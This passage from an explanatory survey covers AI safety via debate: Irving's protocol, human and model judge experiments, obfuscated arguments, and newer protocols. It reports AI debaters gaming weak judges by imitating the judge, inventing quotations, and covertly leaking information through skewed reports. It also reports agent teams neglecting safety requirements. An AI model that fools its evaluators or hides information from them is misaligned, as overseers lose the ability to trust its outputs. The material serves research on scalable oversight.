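2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, users need only the answer and can skip the debate.

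In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate can skip other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather, because each side has a reason to raise its best objection, so a single line of argument stands in for all the others. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge a move in the board game Go can still count the score after two experts have played the game out.

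Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an open question that experiments have to settle for each kind of task.

### Checking one step out of a million

Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 steps. One system, the proposer, defends a result, and the other, the critic, disputes it. The judge has time to check only one step.

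The proposer states the program's final state and its state after step 524,288. If the final state is wrong, the first or second half must contain a mistake, and the critic says which. The proposer then gives the state in the middle of that half, the critic again picks a half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds a single step is left. The judge runs that step and checks whether it leads from one claimed state to the next.

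An honest proposer always wins because every stretch the critic can choose is correct. A good critic can always beat a dishonest proposer by running the program and picking the half with the mistake. The program must always do the same thing from the same starting point, because two honest runs could end differently if the steps involved chance.

Irving and colleagues used similar reasoning to prove a theorem about how much debate can add to a judge's abilities. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can compute quickly. With one AI system supplying evidence, such as the factors of a number, the judge can also answer questions whose evidence is quick to check. With two competing systems and enough turns, it can solve any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's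 length. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can require unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

"AI safety via debate" tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw six pixels of each image, recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two competing programs chose them.

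### Judges who had not read the story

Early experiments with language made the judge weaker by withholding information from it. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge short quotations that are guaranteed to be genuine.

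Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, with people in all the roles, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

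Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after reading debates, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges got 76%, compared with 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by picking the best of several draft arguments, the judges became more accurate, as one would expect if the truth is easier to defend.

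But much of this benefit may have come from the quotations, since a judge who hasn't read a story will do better after seeing the passages that matter. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped less there and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Tasks like these are more relevant to research, because an open research question has no hidden text that contains the answer.

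### Judges who could see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps weak judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy because the model never has to defend an answer it would judge incorrect.

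Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after receiving a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no difference.

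Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read either a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an exchange with a single adviser, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51% before and 49% after). When several judges' answers were combined in a weighted vote, debate raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

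These are real improvements, but 58% is not much better than guessing between two options. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could also be due to chance.

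### Training with a critic

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments only had existing models argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early success in training models by debate, after previous attempts had produced no clear benefit.

The most informative test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model played both a proposer that wrote solutions and a critic that attacked them. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

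Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent. The judge's own analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between them. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more. On questions without known answers, a developer can't measure when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that depends on stopping at the right moment isn't much use.

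The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited each critique to between 50 and 150 words. They had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for this and had almost stopped by the end of training. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

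In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

### Reviews inside a team of agents

A critic in a debate earns a reward for finding fault. Agents on a team may also review each other's work, but usually without such a reward. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reviews keep a team's work safe.

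In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

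Teams generally favoured it less than a single agent did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. For two less capable models, the difference was about 5 points or less.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Much of the problem was that agents kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished system, and they often ignored problems they noticed or treated them as someone else's job.

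The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test debate, and their task was a choice between two goals rather than a question with a true answer. Still, asking agents to criticise each other isn't enough when none of them is responsible for the result.

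### A flaw that neither side can find

The critic in the million-step example could always pick the half with the error because it could run the program. In many arguments, neither debater has an equivalent check. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that this caused serious trouble when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

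The simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater says the number isn't prime, which a quick test can show without finding the factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the range of possible factors in two, and claims that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that the claim is false for at least one part, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the honest debater has to guess at every split, the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and reaching a single factor would take far more than 20 splits.

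The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because the honest debater also needs one to prove that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Whichever debater makes the long argument, the other can't point to an error in it.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, since everyone knows factoring is hard. Their physics debates were more difficult. To defend a doubtful answer, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes that claim is true and picks another in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so the argument almost certainly contains a false one. But each claim looks reasonable, and nobody knows which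 one to attack.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. In one physics problem, less than half of the honest side's argument already contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if an AI system's own reasoning is short, a version in steps that people can judge may be too long for the system to write.

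Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for errors or would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong.

### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, removes the need to find the error:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
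3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something the judge can check.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, that subclaim will be true about nine times in ten, as the estimator predicted. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error from itself. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the estimator can reject the claim without knowing where the error is.

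This could also make an honest prover lose. If a true claim depends on 1,000 subclaims, an estimator could give each a 99.9% chance of being true and still conclude that the whole argument has only a 37% chance. The prover would have to show that 99.9% should be 100%, which is too small a difference for most judges to detect. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion.

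Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, according to Li and colleagues, so the method can still fail on a particular one. They also note that the estimator's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the prover does, which makes training harder. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first attempt to train language models with this method from start to finish, on questions about long texts. The attempt failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

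### Picking a paper at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 works for the same kind of argument but is simpler. Suppose an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept the assumption if most of the 99 correct papers on the subject support it. The system identifies 66 papers as supporting it. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least 17/66, or about 26%, of picking a false one. The debate then moves to that paper, and the system has to defend its claim about it in the same way.

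If the system had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false example would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the system then loses.

Random picks become less likely to succeed as the argument gets deeper. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, the critic has at least a 1/4³, or 1/64, chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 293 times raises this minimum to 99%. An argument that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels has far more parts than that at the bottom, 970,299 in total.

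Unlike prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee holds on average, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

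The drawback is that a proposer can lose even when its claim is true. If 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the proposer still loses. A mathematical proof would also fail the sensitivity test, because one wrong step would invalidate it. Li and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for questions that rely on fuzzy human judgments, where nobody should trust a conclusion that a single misjudgment could overturn. But many research papers depend on one or two key analyses, and a proposer defending such a paper's conclusion would lose this kind of debate until somebody found independent support for it.

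### What else the judge learns

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the judge correctly decides that it does. The winner had 20 sound studies to choose from and picked the ones that also make a competitor's drug look bad. The judge may still come away with a worse opinion of the competitor's drug than the full evidence supports.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, used a mathematical model to study a debater who must report probabilities accurately but is allowed small errors. By skewing each report slightly one way, the debater can convey information about a question the judge never asked. Each skew is too small to lose the debate, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for skews that persist over several rounds, which limits the problem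 but doesn't remove it.

The model measures how much the judge could learn about the second question, not whether the judge ends up with a false belief. Experiments would have to show how much this matters with real judges. But the worry is practical for a research assistant, since a scientist who asks about one result will usually remember the rest of the argument.

### Facts that nobody can compute

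Most of the theory of debate treats a hard question as a long computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that advanced AI systems' advantage over people will more likely come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. For example, a model that predicts protein shapes has learned what proteins in nature are like, and probably hasn't found a fast way to solve the problem in general.

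Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge that a debater can break into steps from knowledge that it can't easily break down. A calculation is an example of the first, and a feeling for which experiments tend to work, gained from seeing thousands of them, is an example of the second. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they can't prove to a layperson.

Lechner and colleagues modelled debaters who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. In some cases, opposing debaters could never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones would make only a fixed number of mistakes. The researchers also found cases where the judge's errors multiply the debaters' mistakes. If debaters would make at most 10 mistakes with a perfect judge, 5 wrong verdicts could cause a number of mistakes proportional to 10 × 5. In ordinary learning from labels, the number would grow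 roughly in step with the wrong labels. These results show that competition isn't always the best way to learn from a judge, but not that the cases they describe are common.

### When neither debater knows the answer

Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin is never revealed. Many research questions are like this until somebody does the experiment. Two AI systems could argue about whether the glaucoma drug ripasudil would slow macular degeneration, but neither has seen the result of a trial. A judge could still learn from the debate which earlier studies are relevant and how weak they are. But if the judge had to name a winner, it might choose the more persuasive side, and training on such verdicts would reward persuasion.

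For open problems, the best answer is often that nobody knows yet. The original debate rules allow a debater to say so, but experiments that assign each side an answer do not. Google's co-scientist also has to pick a winner in each of its simulated debates.

None of the debate experiments described here used an open research question. Kenton and colleagues say the most important unanswered question is whether their result holds where nobody can check the answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest predicting when debate will help by testing whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does, but that test requires known correct answers.

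Debate looks more useful for checking completed research, because a critic can point to existing evidence. In First Proof, ChatGPT credited a theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it. A critic only needed to name the paper so the judge could check it. In InnovationEval, a critic could have pointed to the repeated training runs in the logs. It is harder to judge an objection like the one to the TabPFN paper, that a few failed signals don't justify a general conclusion. The judge would have to know how many failures are enough, and the proposer could always argue that it had tested the most promising signals.
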